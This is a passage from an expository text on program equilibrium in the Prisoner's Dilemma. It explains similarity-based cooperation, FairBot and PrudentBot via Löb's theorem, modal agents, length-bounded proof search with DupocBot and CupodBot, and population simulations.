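Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, replace the exact comparison with a measure of how different the two players' policies are. Each player submits a policy that sees only this measure, a single number with some random noise added. A mediator might supply the number, or the agents might be able to see that they come from the same code base. This partial transparency is more realistic than full access to an opponent's code.

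The simplest policies use a threshold: a policy with threshold θ cooperates if the number it sees is at most θ, and otherwise defects. If the players choose thresholds θ₁ and θ₂, player i's policy sees

|θ₁ − θ₂| + Zᵢ

where Z₁ and Z₂ are independent random numbers, uniform between 0 and 1. With thresholds of 1/2 and 3/4, for example, the true difference is 1/4. The first policy then cooperates if its noise is at most 1/4 and the second if its noise is at most 1/2, so they cooperate with probabilities of 1/4 and 1/2.

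If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate and each player gets 2. Suppose player 1 tries to exploit this by lowering their threshold by a small amount x. Player 1's policy is now stricter by x, and the difference it sees has also grown by x, so its probability of cooperating falls by 2x. Player 2's policy sees the larger difference too, and its probability falls by x. With the standard payoffs, a player who cooperates with probability p, against an opponent who cooperates with probability q, gets 3q − p on average. Player 1 therefore gets

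3(1 − x) − (1 − 2x) = 2 − x

which is less than before. Raising the threshold is worse still, because player 2 cooperates less and player 1 saves nothing. Two thresholds of 1 are therefore in equilibrium.

The same calculation shows how large the benefit of cooperation must be. If player 1 lowers its threshold by x, it defects in a further 2x of cases and gains 1 in each, but it loses the benefit of player 2's cooperation, G, in x of them. The equilibrium therefore holds only if G is at least 2, and with the standard payoffs G is 3. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when G is at least 2, such policies have only two kinds of equilibrium. Either both thresholds are 0 or lower and both policies always defect, or both players choose the same threshold θ, above 0 and no higher than 1. In the second kind, each policy cooperates with probability θ, and the standard payoffs give each player 2θ.

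The shape of the noise also affects how often the policies can cooperate. If G is exactly 2 and the noise follows a bell curve, the thresholds must be equal and no higher than the curve's peak, so each policy cooperates at most half the time.

All these equilibria treat the players equally, unlike the arrangement with q = 1/3, but that equality depends on the measure of difference. Oesterheld and colleagues prove their own folk theorem, which says that a suitable measure can support any outcome that gives both players at least their minimax values. Their proof uses a measure that is 0 when the opponent submits the one intended policy and 1 otherwise, which amounts to CliqueBot's test.

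A further theorem rules out such measures by assuming that nothing looks more similar to a policy than its own copy, that the measure treats the two players alike, and that a large difference gives little information about the opponent. The theorem applies to symmetric games in which each player's action adds a fixed amount to each payoff, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Under these conditions, if an equilibrium gives the players unequal payoffs, some other equilibrium is better for at least one of them and worse for neither. The proof uses the fact that a player who gets less than the opponent could do better by submitting a copy of the opponent's policy.

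### Neural networks that learn to use similarity

With threshold policies, each player chooses only one number. To test whether neural networks could learn something similar, Oesterheld and colleagues built a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which even cooperating is complicated. They ran these experiments in 2023, before the work that gave similarity signals to language models. Each network receives random inputs and produces an output for each. One fixed function gives the fully cooperative output and another gives the fully uncooperative one, and the payoffs depend on how close each network comes to these two functions. Each player gets −1 if both cooperate fully and −5 if both defect fully. The networks also receive a noisy measure of how far apart their outputs are on average.

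Oesterheld and colleagues trained the two networks in turns, adjusting one in small steps to score better against the current version of the other. When they started from random networks, all 26 runs ended at or near mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26. Cooperating only with similar opponents improves a network's score if the opponent already does the same. Against any other kind of network, defecting is at least as good, so nothing moves the networks toward cooperation.

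They then added a preliminary stage, in which each network learned to score well both against a copy of itself and against randomly generated networks. In all 28 runs, this produced networks that cooperated when the difference was small and moved towards defection as it grew. After the networks in each pair had trained against each other, 26 of the 28 pairs still cooperated to some extent. The average payoff over all 28 runs was −2.77, slightly more than halfway from mutual defection to full cooperation. The two players' payoffs differed by only 0.04 on average, which is consistent with the theorem about equal payoffs.

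The networks cooperated almost fully after the preliminary stage, but quickly lost some of that cooperation once they began adapting to each other. The final pairs may not be equilibria in the strict sense, because training in small steps can stop at a point where a larger change would still benefit one of the networks. A training method that takes the opponent's learning into account also led to cooperation, though less reliably.

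The choice of practice opponents may be a more serious limitation. A randomly generated network is easy to tell apart from a copy, but an opponent that has learned to defect may look much more like one. Oesterheld and colleagues expect their method to sometimes produce networks that cooperate with opponents too different from themselves, and these networks could be exploited.

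## Programs that search for proofs about each other

CliqueBot defects against any opponent whose text differs from its own, regardless of how that opponent would behave. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaces the comparison of texts with mathematical proof. Its basic program, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. An extra space in the opponent's code or a different programming language makes no difference, as long as FairBot can still prove that the opponent cooperates.

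When two FairBots meet, each searches for a proof about a program that is searching for a proof about it. The code alone seems to allow both to cooperate, because each finds a proof that the other will, or both to defect, because no such proof exists. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules out mutual defection.

### Löb's theorem

FairBot looks for proofs in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Programs and proofs are finite texts that we can encode as numbers, so statements about what a program outputs, or about what PA can prove, have equivalents in arithmetic. Logicians write □φ ("box φ") for the arithmetical statement that some number encodes a PA proof of φ. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, distinguishes □φ, which is a sentence that can appear in a PA proof, from the claim that PA proves φ, which we make from outside the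 system.

Löb's theorem depends on three facts about the box, where the arrow means "if … then":

- If PA proves φ, then PA also proves □φ, because checking a given proof is a finite calculation.
- PA proves that □(φ → ψ) and □φ together imply □ψ, because joining the two proofs gives a proof of ψ.
- PA proves □φ → □□φ, which is the fact about checking proofs, now proved inside PA.

One might expect PA to prove □φ → φ for every φ, since this only states that φ is true if PA can prove it. Löb's theorem shows that PA can do so only when it can prove φ itself:

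If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

To see why, suppose PA proves □φ → φ. The technique behind quining also works for sentences, so there is a sentence L that PA proves equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ", or □L → φ. PA can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose □L.
2. Then □□L, because whatever is provable is provably so.
3. Also □(□L → φ), because L is provably equivalent to □L → φ.
4. Joining the proofs in lines 2 and 3 gives □φ.
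5. Since □φ → φ, it follows that φ.
6. Lines 1 to 5 establish □L → φ, which is equivalent to L. PA has therefore proved L.
7. Having proved L, PA can also prove □L, and line 6 then gives φ.

Now let φ be a false statement such as 0 = 1. Then □φ → φ means that PA has no proof of 0 = 1, that is, that PA is consistent. So if PA proves its own consistency, it also proves 0 = 1. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and it is an obstacle for programs that need to prove that another program's search will fail.

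### Two FairBots

Take two FairBots whose authors used different programming languages. Let A be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and B the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1. PA can prove each of these lines:

1. □B → A, because FairBot 1 cooperates if there is a proof that FairBot 2 does.
2. □A → B, for the same reason with the programs reversed.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of both statements yields a proof of each.
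4. □(A and B) → (A and B), from lines 1 to 3.
5. A and B, by Löb's theorem.

PA therefore contains a proof that both programs cooperate, so each program finds the proof it needs and cooperates. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Vladimir Slepnev, who had proved it in an unpublished draft.

The outcome depends on which action requires a proof. Consider a program that defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. Replacing "cooperates" with "defects" in the five lines shows that two such programs defect against each other.

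The two FairBots can use different axioms. One could search for proofs in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, and the other in PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. These systems contradict each other, but everything provable in PA is provable in both, which is enough for the argument.

### Safe, but too generous

Barasz and colleagues call a program unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. FairBot cooperates only after finding a proof in PA that its opponent cooperates, so it is unexploitable if PA is sound, meaning that everything PA proves is true.

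An opponent can therefore get at most 2 against FairBot. If FairBot cooperates, the opponent cooperates too and gets 2, and if FairBot defects, the opponent gets 0 or −1. Two FairBots get 2 each, so they are in program equilibrium. Either player could also switch to a differently written FairBot without losing anything, which is not true of CliqueBots.

FairBot's weakness is that it fails to exploit CooperateBot, the program that always cooperates. PA easily proves that CooperateBot cooperates, so FairBot cooperates and gets 2, although it would get 3 by defecting.

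Barasz and colleagues use a deliberately silly example to argue that you have no obligation to cooperate with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates. You have a cold and must decide whether to go out and risk infecting your friends. The virus could mutate and put you in hospital, where it might start an outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus is a CooperateBot, yet nobody feels obliged to repay it by infecting their friends. The example works because a virus's welfare doesn't matter. If the opponent's welfare matters to you, it belongs in your payoffs, and Barasz and colleagues note that the game may then no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

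### PrudentBot

PrudentBot is meant to defect against CooperateBot without losing the cooperation of FairBot. It cooperates if both of these conditions hold, and otherwise defects:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, the program that always defects.

PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. The condition about DefectBot tests whether the opponent's cooperation depends on what it can prove about the other player. CooperateBot cooperates even with DefectBot, so it fails the test, and PrudentBot defects against it.

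PA alone is too weak for this test. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so it could also prove that DefectBot cooperates only if it were inconsistent. To prove that FairBot's search fails, PA would therefore have to prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. PA+1 has PA's consistency as an axiom, so it can prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. It can prove the same of PrudentBot, which lets two PrudentBots cooperate.

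The table gives the payoffs for all the matches among the four programs, with the row program's payoff first.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **DefectBot** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **FairBot** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

Against these four opponents, PrudentBot totals 7, FairBot 6, DefectBot 3 and CooperateBot 2. PrudentBot's lead over FairBot comes entirely from the match with CooperateBot. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* adds that FairBot against PrudentBot is stable in a stronger sense than Nash equilibrium requires. Even if both players changed programs together, neither could do better without the other doing worse.

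### Computing a match without searching for proofs

FairBot and PrudentBot belong to a class that Barasz and colleagues call modal agents. A modal agent's action depends only on what is provable about how its opponent acts, either against the agent itself or against simpler modal agents. If Q stands for "the opponent cooperates with me" and R for "the opponent cooperates with DefectBot", the two programs have these formulas:

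FairBot cooperates ↔ □Q

PrudentBot cooperates ↔ □Q and □(PA is consistent → not R)

The double arrow means "if and only if". The second part of PrudentBot's formula expresses provability in PA+1, because a statement is provable in PA+1 exactly when PA proves that it follows from PA's consistency.

A match between two modal agents gives a set of equations in which each agent's action depends on the other's. Without boxes, such equations may not have exactly one solution: p ↔ p has two, and p ↔ not p has none. Programs that simply copy or reverse an opponent's action have this problem. In a modal agent's formula, however, every reference to an action is inside a box. A theorem of provability logic, the branch of logic that studies the box, guarantees that equations of this kind have exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence. For example, the only solution of p ↔ □p is "true", so FairBot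 cooperates with itself.

There is a mechanical way to find the solution. It evaluates every statement at level 0, then at level 1, and so on, by these rules:

- □φ is true at a level if φ is true at every lower level. Level 0 has no lower levels, so every boxed statement is true there.
- "PA+1 proves φ" is true at a level if φ is true at every lower level other than level 0.

Level 0 represents the case where PA is inconsistent and therefore proves everything. At level 1, PA is consistent but PA+1 is not, and each further level adds one more consistent system. If PA is sound, all these systems are consistent, so the actual outcome is the value a statement settles on as the levels rise. The statement must settle because a boxed statement that is false at one level is false at every higher level, so it can change only once.

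Here is the method applied to FairBot against PrudentBot. The last two rows replace PrudentBot with a weaker version that uses PA for both its conditions.

| Statement | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Higher levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot cooperates with DefectBot | true | false | false | false |
| FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot | true | true | true | true |
| PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot | true | true | true | true |
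| FairBot cooperates with the weaker version | true | true | false | false |
| The weaker version cooperates with FairBot | true | false | false | false |

FairBot cooperates with DefectBot only at level 0, where PA proves even that DefectBot cooperates. PrudentBot tests whether its opponent defects against DefectBot, and it uses PA+1, which excludes level 0, so FairBot passes at every level. Each program then cooperates at a given level if the other cooperates at all lower levels. This condition holds at every level, so FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate with each other.

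The weaker version defects at level 1 because its test includes level 0 and therefore counts FairBot as a program that cooperates with DefectBot. At level 2, FairBot's condition fails because the weaker version defected at level 1, and from then on both defect.

The same method gives the outcome when FairBot meets a program designed to do the opposite of what FairBot does, by cooperating if it can prove that FairBot defects. FairBot cooperates at levels 0 and 1 and then defects, while its opponent cooperates only at level 0, so the outcome is mutual defection. The opponent fails to do the opposite because PA has no proof that FairBot defects, since FairBot cooperates at the lowest levels.

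Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff, who co-wrote *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, also wrote a program that works out the outcome of any match between reasonably simple modal agents without searching for a proof, according to a post of the same title on the forum LessWrong.

Modal agents respond only to what their opponents provably do. CliqueBot is therefore not a modal agent, since it can treat two programs differently even when they provably always act alike.

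PrudentBot's formula refers to a third program, DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent needs some such reference if it is to cooperate provably with FairBot and still defect against CooperateBot. Suppose an agent considers only how the opponent acts towards it, and PA proves that it cooperates with FairBot. FairBot will find that proof, so PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with the agent. PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates with the agent too. The agent's formula therefore cannot distinguish the two opponents, and the agent must also cooperate with CooperateBot.

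Even a test against DefectBot can exclude safe partners. A reply to the forum post *Is there only one FairBot?* describes a program that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates (□□Q). This program is unexploitable and cooperates with itself, yet PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot defects because the program cooperates with DefectBot at levels 0 and 1, and PrudentBot's test ignores only level 0. If PrudentBot tested its opponents in PA+2, which adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, it would ignore level 1 too, and the two programs would cooperate. Barasz and colleagues recommend using such stronger systems for the test because they let PrudentBot cooperate with more programs without becoming exploitable.

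### No best program

PrudentBot does at least as well as the other three programs against every opponent in the table, but no program does at least as well as every other program against every possible opponent. For any program X, someone can write an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with everything else. X gets at most 0 against this opponent, while any other program that always defects gets 3. The economists Luca Anderlini and David Canning had already found similar obstacles in the early 1990s for Turing machines that can read each other's code.

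That opponent identifies X by its text, which a modal agent cannot do. But restricting the competition to modal agents does not help much, because if two modal agents ever act differently against some modal agent, another modal agent cooperates with one and defects against the other. For instance, TrollBot cooperates with a program only if PA proves that the program cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets 2 against TrollBot, while PrudentBot gets 0 because it doesn't cooperate with DefectBot.

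Doing well is difficult even if we set aside TrollBot as perverse and consider only opponents that reward cooperation. WaitFairBot is one such opponent. It has one version for each whole number K, which cooperates if PA+K is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates. PA+K is consistent, so the first condition never prevents cooperation. But to prove that WaitFairBot cooperates, an opponent must also prove this consistency, which it cannot do if its proof system is too weak. FairBot fails even at K = 0, because PA would have to prove its own consistency.

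A version of FairBot that searches in PA+(K+1) achieves mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot at that K, but not at K+1. Barasz and colleagues state that every modal agent that defects against DefectBot likewise fails to achieve mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough, but they omit the full proof because of its length.

Judging programs only by their results against modal agents can also make a program look safer than it is. JustBot cooperates with an opponent if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. It takes the same action as FairBot in every match, and no modal agent can exploit it, because modal agents treat the two programs alike. But a program that checks for FairBot's exact text can cooperate with FairBot and defect against everything else. JustBot cooperates with this program and gets −1.

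These results don't rule out every useful standard. Barasz and colleagues expect that programs like TrollBot and JustBot would rarely arise naturally, and think PrudentBot may be good enough against the opponents one is likely to meet. They did not find a precise way to define those opponents. The theory also doesn't help much in games with several attractive outcomes. Programs like FairBot can turn such a game into a bargaining problem, but they give the players no way to settle it.

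### A search that never ends

The main objection to FairBot is that nobody can run it. PA has infinitely many proofs, so a program that searches all of them can stop only if it finds the proof it needs. There is no proof that DefectBot cooperates, so FairBot would search forever instead of defecting. Barasz and colleagues avoid this problem by treating their agents as arithmetical formulas, which are true or false whether or not anyone can compute them.

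The method of levels is a partial answer, since it always finishes. A real program could use it to play exactly as FairBot would against any opponent that submits a modal formula. But if the opponent submits ordinary code, the program must first find out whether that code follows a modal formula, and which one. No general method can do this for arbitrary code.

The more direct remedy is to limit the length of the proofs. Barasz and colleagues say that Löb's theorem has versions for proofs of limited length, and that all their theorems carry over with suitable limits. Levine considers it an open question how large a limit two FairBots need. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out a further difficulty with PrudentBot. Once there is a limit, proving that an opponent's search failed may take a longer proof than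 that search allowed. PrudentBot then needs a larger limit rather than a stronger system such as PA+1.

Shorter proofs would also help. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* gives an argument for group cooperation that it describes as roughly three times more efficient in proof length or complexity. It relies on a lemma by James Payor, which states that if PA proves □(□φ → φ) → φ, then PA proves φ. The lemma's proof needs no self-referential sentence. Since φ implies □φ → φ, a proof of φ would yield a proof of □φ → φ, and φ would then follow by assumption. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □φ → φ. PA therefore also proves □(□φ → φ), and the assumption gives φ.

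Duclaux and colleagues report that A. M. Berns's 2026 library ModalAgents formalises the modal agents of the 2014 paper in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The library keeps the unlimited notion of provability and has no measure of proof length, so it does not resolve the practical objection. Barasz and colleagues claimed only to have shown that this kind of cooperation is possible. They warned that even the versions with limited proofs might need intractably long computations, and that the programs must be able to rely on the source code they receive.

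FairBot follows a fixed rule about what it can prove about its opponent and never compares its own options, so it also avoids the problem of spurious proofs. A program that chose by proving what would follow from each of its actions could choose badly because of spurious proofs about the actions it does not take.

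## Proof search with a length limit

DupocBot (Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation) is a version of FairBot that searches only proofs of up to k characters, so it always halts.

Two DupocBots cooperate if k is large enough, even though the limit seems to rule this out because no proof of k characters can contain an endless regress of proofs about proofs. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists whether the two would cooperate. At first neither he nor any of them reached the right answer by a valid argument.

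### Löb's theorem for short proofs

Critch measures a proof's length in characters rather than lines, because a single line can be arbitrarily long. He writes □ₖφ for the statement that φ has a proof of at most k characters. The proof system must be able to describe any computation, define abbreviations, and write numbers in binary, so that writing k takes only about log₂ k characters, or 40 for a trillion.

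The system must also be able to verify its own proofs. Let e(k) be a length such that whenever □ₖφ holds, □ₖφ itself has a proof of at most e(k) characters. The theorem is then as follows.

Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f be a computable function that grows faster than e(c log k) for every constant c. If the system proves

for every k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k)

then there is a threshold k₀ such that the system proves p(k) for every k above k₀.

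If e(k) is proportional to k, which Critch thinks reasonable for practical systems, f only has to grow faster than log k.

The proof follows that of the original theorem but keeps track of lengths. Choose a function g that grows faster than log k, but slowly enough that e(g(k)) stays far below f(k). Let ψ(k) be a sentence equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)". For large k, the system can reason like this:

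1. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters.
2. The system can confirm that proof within e(g(k)) characters.
3. Joining the two proofs, and adding some multiple of log k characters to write out k, gives a proof of p(k) that fits within f(k).
4. By the theorem's assumption, p(k) follows.
5. Lines 1 to 4 establish ψ(k). They do so for all large k at once, so they form a single proof of fixed length.
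6. Applying this proof to a particular k takes only about log k more characters, so for large k the result fits within g(k).
7. Since ψ(k) is true and has a proof of at most g(k) characters, p(k) follows.

Let p(k) be the statement that two DupocBots with limit k cooperate with each other. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, both programs find it and cooperate, so p(k) is true. This implication is the theorem's assumption with f(k) = k. Two DupocBots therefore cooperate whenever k is above the threshold. If k is too small for any proof to fit, both defect.

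Critch shows that the threshold exists but does not calculate it, and his example of an "extremely large" limit is 10¹⁰⁰. The sample code in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* could not complete a search even with a limit of 100, because it tries every string of printable characters in alphabetical order, and there are about 10²⁰⁰ strings within that limit. But the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If both programs try the right proof first, they can stop and cooperate almost at once.

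### Different limits

When two programs have different limits, one may also be unable to prove anything about the other. A proof about an opponent has to identify the opponent's code, which contains its limit. If a program reads only proofs of up to 1,000 characters, none of them is long enough to contain a claim about an opponent whose limit is 2,000 binary digits long.

Critch therefore gives each program an allowance on top of its own limit. A program with limit k searches proofs of up to k + G(ℓ) characters, where ℓ is the length of its opponent's code. The allowance must satisfy

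G(ℓ) > 6f(2^ℓ)

where f grows more slowly than k but still faster than e(c log k). The 2^ℓ appears because code that contains the number n in binary is at least log₂ n characters long, so 2^ℓ is at least n. If e(k) is proportional to k, one can take f(k) = (log₂ k)², and an allowance of 7ℓ² is enough.

This time, let p(k) be the statement that any two such programs cooperate if both their limits are above k. Suppose p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters. Applying the proof to two limits m and n makes it a few times longer and adds a few multiples of log m and log n. The allowances cover the extra length, so each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate. The theorem then implies that p(k) is true for all large k.

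The argument applies to any two programs that cooperate whenever a proof within their extended limit shows that the opponent cooperates. But plain DupocBots have no allowance, so the argument doesn't cover them if their limits differ.

### The friendlier program does worse

CupodBot (Cooperate Unless Proof Of Defection) is DupocBot with cooperation and defection swapped. If its proofs are limited to 10 characters, it cooperates even with DefectBot, because no proof that DefectBot defects is that short. If the limit is a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it finds a proof and defects.

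Two CupodBots with unlimited searches defect against each other, and Critch, Dennis and Russell use the bounded theorem to prove that two CupodBots with the same large limit do too. This happens even though CupodBot never defects against a cooperator and so seems friendlier than DupocBot, which never cooperates with a defector. With the standard payoffs, two CupodBots get 0 each and two DupocBots get 2 each.

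A fairly short proof settles what two CupodBots do. If no short proof existed, both searches would fail and both programs would cooperate, but it is a mistake to assume that none exists. The equivalent mistake about DupocBots is very common. When Critch, Dennis and Russell presented that match to about 100 computer science students and faculty, about 95% predicted, even after five minutes of discussion, that the search would run out and the programs would defect.

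Proof search can also produce cooperation that is likely rather than certain. Suppose a program searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. If two such programs use q = 0.9 and a large enough limit on proof length, the probability that both cooperate is at least 0.8, and it is 0.81 if their random choices are independent.

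Critch, Dennis and Russell suggest that institutions could use the same reasoning. Suppose two companies have inspected each other's records, and each has a policy of cooperating once it concludes that the other will. They could sign a statement that both are going to cooperate. The statement is circular and enforces nothing, but reading it could be enough to trigger both policies. Companies that resemble CupodBots could defect for the same reason, so they would do well to change their policies before they open their records. It is partly a conjecture that such a simple argument works, since the known proof relies on the more abstract sentence ψ.

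Two further programs look for proofs of "if" statements. CIMCIC (Cooperate If My Cooperation Implies Cooperation) cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's cooperation. With large limits, it cooperates with its own copy and with DupocBot. DIMCID (Defect If My Cooperation Implies Defection) defects if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's defection. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* wrongly lists cooperation with CooperateBot as an easy example of what DIMCID does, as Duclaux and colleagues prove. An "if" statement is true when its condition is false, so a proof that DIMCID defects would also prove the statement that DIMCID is looking for, and would therefore make it defect. By the bounded theorem, DIMCID then defects against every opponent once its limit is large enough.

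### Ten open problems

Critch, Dennis and Russell left ten problems open. Three are matches that the bounded theorem does not settle: DupocBot against CupodBot, CupodBot against CIMCIC, and DupocBot against DIMCID. Three more ask for programs:

- a DupocBot that halts and cooperates with its copy on an ordinary computer, which they expect to be possible
- a PrudentBot with a limit on proof length
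- a program for a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma with a third action, more tempting and more harmful than defection, that aims for mutual cooperation, then for mutual defection, and takes the third action only as a last resort

Two problems concern the size of the limits. The first is to develop a general theory of how long the proofs in such matches must be, and the second is to write a version of Barasz and Herreshoff's match-solving program that outputs the limit each player needs. The third problem is whether Löb's theorem has a more direct proof, which would refer to itself as a whole instead of using a special sentence. The fourth is when a population that contains DupocBots will come to reward cooperation that is easy to verify.

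DIMCID always defects, so DupocBot never finds a proof that DIMCID cooperates, and both programs defect. The outcomes of the other two matches depend on what one program can prove about the failure of the other's search.

### Exchanging the labels

DupocBot and CupodBot are mirror images, which suggests that one would cooperate and the other defect. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it would be the one to defect. Critch, Dennis and Russell conjectured this outcome but pointed out a gap in the argument. Exchanging the two actions in the programs does not exchange them in the proof system. If the system represents cooperation as 0 and defection as 1, a proof about cooperation might be slightly shorter than the corresponding proof about defection, and a search with a length limit could find only the shorter one.

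Duclaux and colleagues close this gap by specifying a proof system that treats the two actions alike. They add two symbols to PA, one for each action, and an axiom that one of the symbols means 0 and the other means 1, without specifying which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols it contains.

Exchanging the two action symbols throughout any proof in this system gives a valid proof of the exchanged statement, with exactly the same length. This works because the axioms of PA don't contain these symbols, the new axiom still holds after the exchange, and the rules of logic work the same for all symbols. However, the system refers to programs by number, and exchanging two symbols doesn't change a number. Duclaux and colleagues therefore build the action symbols into each program's name, so that the exchange turns the name of DupocBot into the name of CupodBot.

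Suppose DupocBot and CupodBot play each other with the same limit. Exchanging the two actions everywhere turns each program into the other and reverses what each of them does, so the two programs must take opposite actions. DupocBot cannot cooperate with a defector, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates, for payoffs of 3 and −1. This holds for every limit, but only if the proof system treats the two action labels alike.

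### Proofs checked by computer

Duclaux and colleagues also formalized their system and results in Lean, a proof-checking language. Language-model agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines. Lean checks every step, so whether the proofs are correct doesn't depend on who wrote them. Readers still have to check that the project's ten base definitions, such as those of proof length and program output, mean what they should.

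About 96,000 of the lines prove a limit on the length the system needs to check its own proofs. Critch, Dennis and Russell had assumed that this length is proportional to the length of the proof being checked. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound, in which e(k) grows like a polynomial of degree 16. The bounded theorem still applies, because it uses e only for proofs whose length is tiny compared with k.

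The formalisation makes the cooperation of two DupocBots more certain, but it doesn't give a threshold either. An estimate based on the polynomial bound would have little practical use, since (log₂ k)¹⁶ is larger than k until k passes about 10³². Checking may actually take far less computation than the bound suggests.

### Proving that a search failed

When DupocBot plays CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. CupodBot cooperates because no proof that DupocBot defects fits within CupodBot's length limit. DupocBot defects only because its own proof search fails, and proving that a search failed can take more characters than the search covered.

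Some true statements about what a program will do have no proof within the length limit. For example, a program might search for a proof of at most k characters that it will defect against its own copy, then cooperate if it finds one and defect otherwise. If it found a proof, it would cooperate, and the proven statement would be false. A sound system cannot prove a false statement, so the search fails and the program defects. The statement that it defects is therefore true but has no proof of at most k characters.

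In other matches, nobody knows whether the proof fits within the length limit. CupodTrollBot cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent's code is exactly that of CupodBot. Its search fails against DupocBot, so it cooperates. DupocBot cooperates too if it can prove, within its own limit, that CupodTrollBot's search failed. Otherwise DupocBot defects and gets a payoff of 3.

Duclaux and colleagues trace such cases to an open question in logic. A contradiction proves everything, so if the system contained a short contradiction, CupodTrollBot's search would succeed. A proof that the search failed therefore also shows that the system contains no contradiction of up to roughly k characters. For any length n, the system can prove that it has no contradiction of up to n characters, since only finitely many proofs are that short. The logicians Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that this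 proof must have at least n^ε characters, for some fixed ε above 0. As far as Duclaux and colleagues know, no one has settled whether about n characters would be enough. If DupocBot could find its proof about CupodTrollBot, the answer would be yes.

They study twelve programs, which form 78 pairs, counting each program against its own copy. They determine the outcomes of 69 pairs, and the other nine depend on this question. One of the nine is CupodBot against CIMCIC, which has three possible outcomes. They also answer another of the ten open problems by defining a PrudentBot with a length limit, but its most important matches remain undecided. When the limits are equal, this PrudentBot and DupocBot both cooperate if the proofs that searches fail fit within the limit, and otherwise both defect. The same is true when PrudentBot plays its own copy.

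### A population of eight programs

Duclaux and colleagues then ask which programs would survive if players could choose among eight of them. The payoffs are standard, and all proof searches have the same large limit. Four of the programs run the opponent against a test program to see what the opponent does.

| Program | When it cooperates | Its payoff against DupocBot |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | always | 2 |
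| DefectBot | never | 0 |
| TitForTatBot | if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot | 2 |
| DBot | if the opponent defects against DefectBot | −1 (undecided) |
| OBot | if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot | 0 |
| EBot | if the opponent defects against DefectBot and cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors its opponent | −1 (undecided) |
| DupocBot | if it proves that the opponent cooperates | 2 |
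| CupodBot | unless it proves that the opponent defects | −1 |

In the two undecided matches, DupocBot would have to prove that its own search fails against DefectBot. The main analysis assumes these proofs exceed the length limit. If they are short enough, both matches end in mutual cooperation, and DBot and EBot each get 2. Either way, no program gets more than 2 against DupocBot.

If players may choose their programs at random, the game has infinitely many equilibria, which fall into three separate groups:

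- In the first group both players always cooperate, and each gets 2.
- The second contains a single equilibrium. Each player chooses CooperateBot with probability 1/2, OBot with probability 1/3 and EBot with probability 1/6. Both cooperate in 11 of 18 matches, and each gets 1.5 on average.
- In the third both players always defect, and each gets 0. They choose DefectBot, or mix it with OBot.

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players choose DupocBot with probability at least 1/9. The rest of the probability goes to CooperateBot and TitForTatBot, which also cooperate with each other and with DupocBot but are open to exploitation. Let c be the probability of CooperateBot and t that of TitForTatBot. A player who switches to DefectBot gets 3 from CooperateBot and 0 from the other two, or 3c on average. A player who switches to OBot gets 2 from CooperateBot, 3 from TitForTatBot and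 0 from DupocBot, or 2c + 3t. Neither switch pays as long as

3c ≤ 2 and 2c + 3t ≤ 2

The largest total that satisfies both conditions is c = 2/3 and t = 2/9, which leaves 1/9 for DupocBot.

Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations in which a program's share grows whenever its payoff is above the average, to see which equilibrium they would reach. All 1,000 populations, each starting from a random mixture of the eight programs, reached full cooperation. DupocBot survived in all of them, with a final share of between 15% and 100%, and CooperateBot and TitForTatBot both survived alongside it in 955.

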